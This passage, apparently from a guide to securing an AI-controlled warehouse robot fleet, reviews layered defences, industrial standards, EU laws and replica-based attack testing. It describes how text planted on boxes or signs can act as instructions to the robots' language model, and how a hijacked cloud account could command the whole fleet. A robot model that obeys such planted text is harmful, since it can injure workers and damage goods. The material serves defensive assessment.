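Testing the layers separately would hide most of this. Against the original 1,000 attempts, authentication alone lets 28% through, segmentation alone 43%, and the interlocks alone about 3%. An assessor who multiplies these gets:

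0.28 × 0.43 × 0.03 = 0.0036, or 3.6 attempts in 1,000

The true figure is more than three times as high because the layers do not fail independently. Every attempt that comes through the cloud service passes authentication, the firewall and the altered scanner.

The owner can fix this by requiring someone to turn a key on the robot before an update can loosen a limit. That brings the total back to 2.6, of which planted text accounts for 1.8. If the warehouse also replaces written labels with codes that a conventional program checks, and stops the robots from treating any text as instructions, the total falls to about 0.8. A second firewall would do nothing against either route.

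Counting attempts also understates the danger from the cloud service, because an attacker who hijacks it commands all 50 robots at once, while a misleading sign affects only the robots that pass it.

Even without any figures, an owner can look for shared weaknesses by listing the passwords, computers, suppliers, cables and people that each layer depends on. Any entry that appears under two layers, such as an administrator's laptop that can change both the firewall and the safety settings, deserves attention before the owner buys a third layer.

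### What standards and laws require

An assessor can check the warehouse against several published standards and laws, which cover networks and machinery in detail but give much less guidance on the model that chooses the movements.

#### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Under these standards, the owner divides the site into zones and lists the conduits, the channels that connect them. Each zone then gets a target security level based on the attacker it should withstand.

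| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach by accident or casually |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | The same, with large resources and strong motivation |

The assessor compares the target with what the zone achieves on seven groups of requirements, including identifying users, protecting integrity and restricting data flow. In the warehouse, the server that directs the fleet might need level 3 and the office level 1.

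AI makes the distinction between levels 2 and 3 less clear, because that distinction depends largely on what the attacker knows about control systems. In Booz Allen's laboratory, AI models reached a robotic arm without engineering documents. An owner who chose level 2 because few criminals understand warehouse robots has reason to reconsider that choice.

The method also tends to overlook text planted where a robot's camera will read it, such as on a cardboard box, because a diagram of zones and conduits normally shows only connections between computers. The assessor can correct this by drawing every camera and microphone as a conduit from an untrusted zone, then asking what a message that arrives there can make the robot do.

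#### ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, with part 1 covering the robot and part 2 its installation. The 2025 edition adds requirements for cybersecurity, though only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, lists new clauses on local control, remote control and a single point of control. The single-point-of-control clause is relevant to takeover because a robot that accepts commands from only one control station at a time is harder to command from a second.

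These limits apply no matter who or what chooses the movement, so they suit a learned controller well. However, they do not prevent harm from movements that stay within them, such as carrying a crate to the wrong bay.

Many AI-controlled machines also fall outside the scope of ISO's *Robotics* (2025). It excludes medical, military and airborne robots, consumer products such as robot vacuums, and service robots that the public can approach, such as a humanoid in a shopping centre. A cart without an arm, like many warehouse robots, normally comes under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. Because part 1 of *Robotics* treats the robot as an incomplete machine, a certificate for the robot does not cover the way a particular warehouse uses it.

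In the European Union, a product that conforms to a harmonised standard listed by the European Commission is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A new regulation replaces that directive in January 2027, so a buyer should check that the standard is also listed under the regulation.

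#### The zero trust guide

Zero trust means that no computer or user gets access just because of where it is in the network. In April 2026, CISA and four other US departments and agencies published a guide that adapts the idea to operational technology. They assume that an intruder is already inside, and advise owners to keep checking that segmentation works. They also recommend that each zone be able to run without outside networks, and that control systems be separate from safety systems. The guide is written mainly for federal agencies, but any owner can use it.

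Much of CISA's guidance concerns cases where security gets in the way of the work. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests providing it through accounts that expire quickly and leave a record of their use. It also recommends deciding in advance which incidents justify a shutdown. Intruders on the safety network may, because a financial loss is better than an injury, but a compromised engineering workstation that is already disconnected may not.

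In its guide, CISA considers digital signatures generally safer than encryption, since an expired certificate will not halt operations if messages remain readable. But operations continue only if the receiver still acts on messages whose signatures it can't verify, and an attacker could exploit this. A reasonable compromise is to accept unverified messages only for a few harmless commands, raise an alarm, and refuse the rest.

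The guide does not mention AI, but it describes specification-based detection, which works like safe operating bounds. This suits robots better than baseline-based detection, which learns normal behaviour. Prompt injection makes the basic principle of zero trust harder to apply to a language model.

The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 does cover AI, so an assessor in a plant needs both documents.

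#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to addressing hijacked AI. It requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not make the machine dangerous, and a wireless failure must not create a hazard. The machine must also record changes to its software.

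Some requirements apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not take them beyond a defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machines. A machine must not change its own safety rules while learning if this could be dangerous. In the warehouse, an assessor could test the first requirement by using signs, false jobs and a hijacked account to try to get a robot to leave its permitted aisles. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.

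The regulation leaves several questions open for learned controllers:

- A manufacturer might argue that a model which stops learning before delivery is not self-evolving, even though its behaviour is hard to predict.
- Software-based safety systems must keep a one-year record of their decisions, but only so that manufacturers can prove compliance to national authorities. An owner who wants to investigate a hijacking should secure access to the record in the purchase contract.
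- The new rules apply to machines that manufacturers put on the market from January 2027. The owner of 50 older robots gets no new protection, and may take on a manufacturer's duties by adding an AI planner that makes them more dangerous.

The detailed AI requirements will come later. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act would have applied to such machines directly, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the requirements into the machinery rules. The European Union's text requires the Commission to write them so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission lists standards for AI under the machinery rules, manufacturers can rely on those listed under the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. But from January 2027 until the new rules apply, which could be more than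 18 months, assessors will have no detailed machinery rules for the AI itself.

Manufacturers objected to the January date in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), which asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity clauses to 11 December 2027 because the clauses were unclear and standards would not be ready until late 2026. IBF Solutions confirms that the planned standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, was delayed. Manufacturers have an interest in delay, but a company can't easily design to a standard that does not exist. EUROGIP's August explanation and the *Webinar* from RISE, a Swedish research institute, still give 20 January 2027 as the regulation's start date.

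#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to industrial equipment. Its main requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027, include secure default settings and security updates for a stated support period. They also cover a manufacturer's own cloud service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, as in the example warehouse.

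Manufacturers have had a duty to report attacks since 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to serious incidents. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month.

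These reports could gradually improve the public record of attacks on robots, but only if manufacturers recognise the attacks. Unauthorised access to a cloud service is plainly a security problem, but a manufacturer may mistake a planted instruction for a model error. The owner can ask the vendor to treat such cases as security incidents and to pass on warnings from other customers.

### Testing on a replica

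These documents cannot replace trying to break the defences. Attacking the working site is risky because it can destroy equipment, as Forescout's researchers did to a PLC. A replica allows harsher tests. The replica should use the same devices, software versions and settings as the real site, and have no connection to that site or the internet.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built ALOHA, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, to speed up such tests. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes how it works. A defender gives the agent a written account of an attack, and the agent reconstructs the steps and runs them against a copy of the target in an isolated environment. If the attack succeeds, the defenders change something and run the attack again.

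The researchers tried this on a simulated water treatment plant that PNNL operates for CISA. The agent reconstructed an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, work that usually takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Speed matters mostly because a team that can reconstruct an attack in an afternoon can retest a firewall rule after every update, rather than perhaps only once.

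Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* presents the comparison with weeks as PNNL's own estimate, not the result of timing two teams against each other. Both organisations benefit from a favourable result. They give no figures for how many attacks the improved defences stopped, so the exercise is better evidence of faster testing than of better protection. The model used, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from 2025. Newer models may well be faster, but they may also help attackers, as Anthropic acknowledges.

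A reconstructed attack may differ from the original in ways that matter. If a defence blocks the copy because of an incidental detail, such as the name of a file, the real attack could still succeed. Defenders should therefore vary the copy after each fix.

For the warehouse, a replica could consist of two robots in a fenced area, a copy of the fleet server, a stand-in for the vendor's cloud service, and padded dummies in place of people. The testers should assume that each layer in turn has already failed. For example, they could give themselves a valid cloud account and then try to make a robot exceed its speed limit. This kind of test would have exposed the shared weakness in the example, because the altered scanner would have let the robot hit a dummy.

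The number of trials also matters. An interlock that fails 2% of the time would pass 150 trials in a row only about 5% of the time, so 150 straight successes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 2%. Ten straight successes are weak evidence, since a device that fails one time in ten would pass ten trials about 35% of the time. This reasoning applies only to faults that happen by chance. An attacker looks for the one condition in which the interlock always fails, so some trials should include unusual loads, wet floors, dark clothing and a person who steps out from behind a shelf.

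A replica built from a network diagram could easily have left out the second cable on the Polish wind farm's router, so the owner still has to record traffic at the real site.

CISA recommends that owners review their response plans at least every quarter and test them every year. It also recommends engineering, safety and operational reviews of changes, with a full backup before and after. An update to the robots' AI model should go through the same process, even when the vendor describes it as routine. The new model may respond differently to the same sign, so the testers should repeat the planted-text trials on the replica before the update reaches the other 48 robots.
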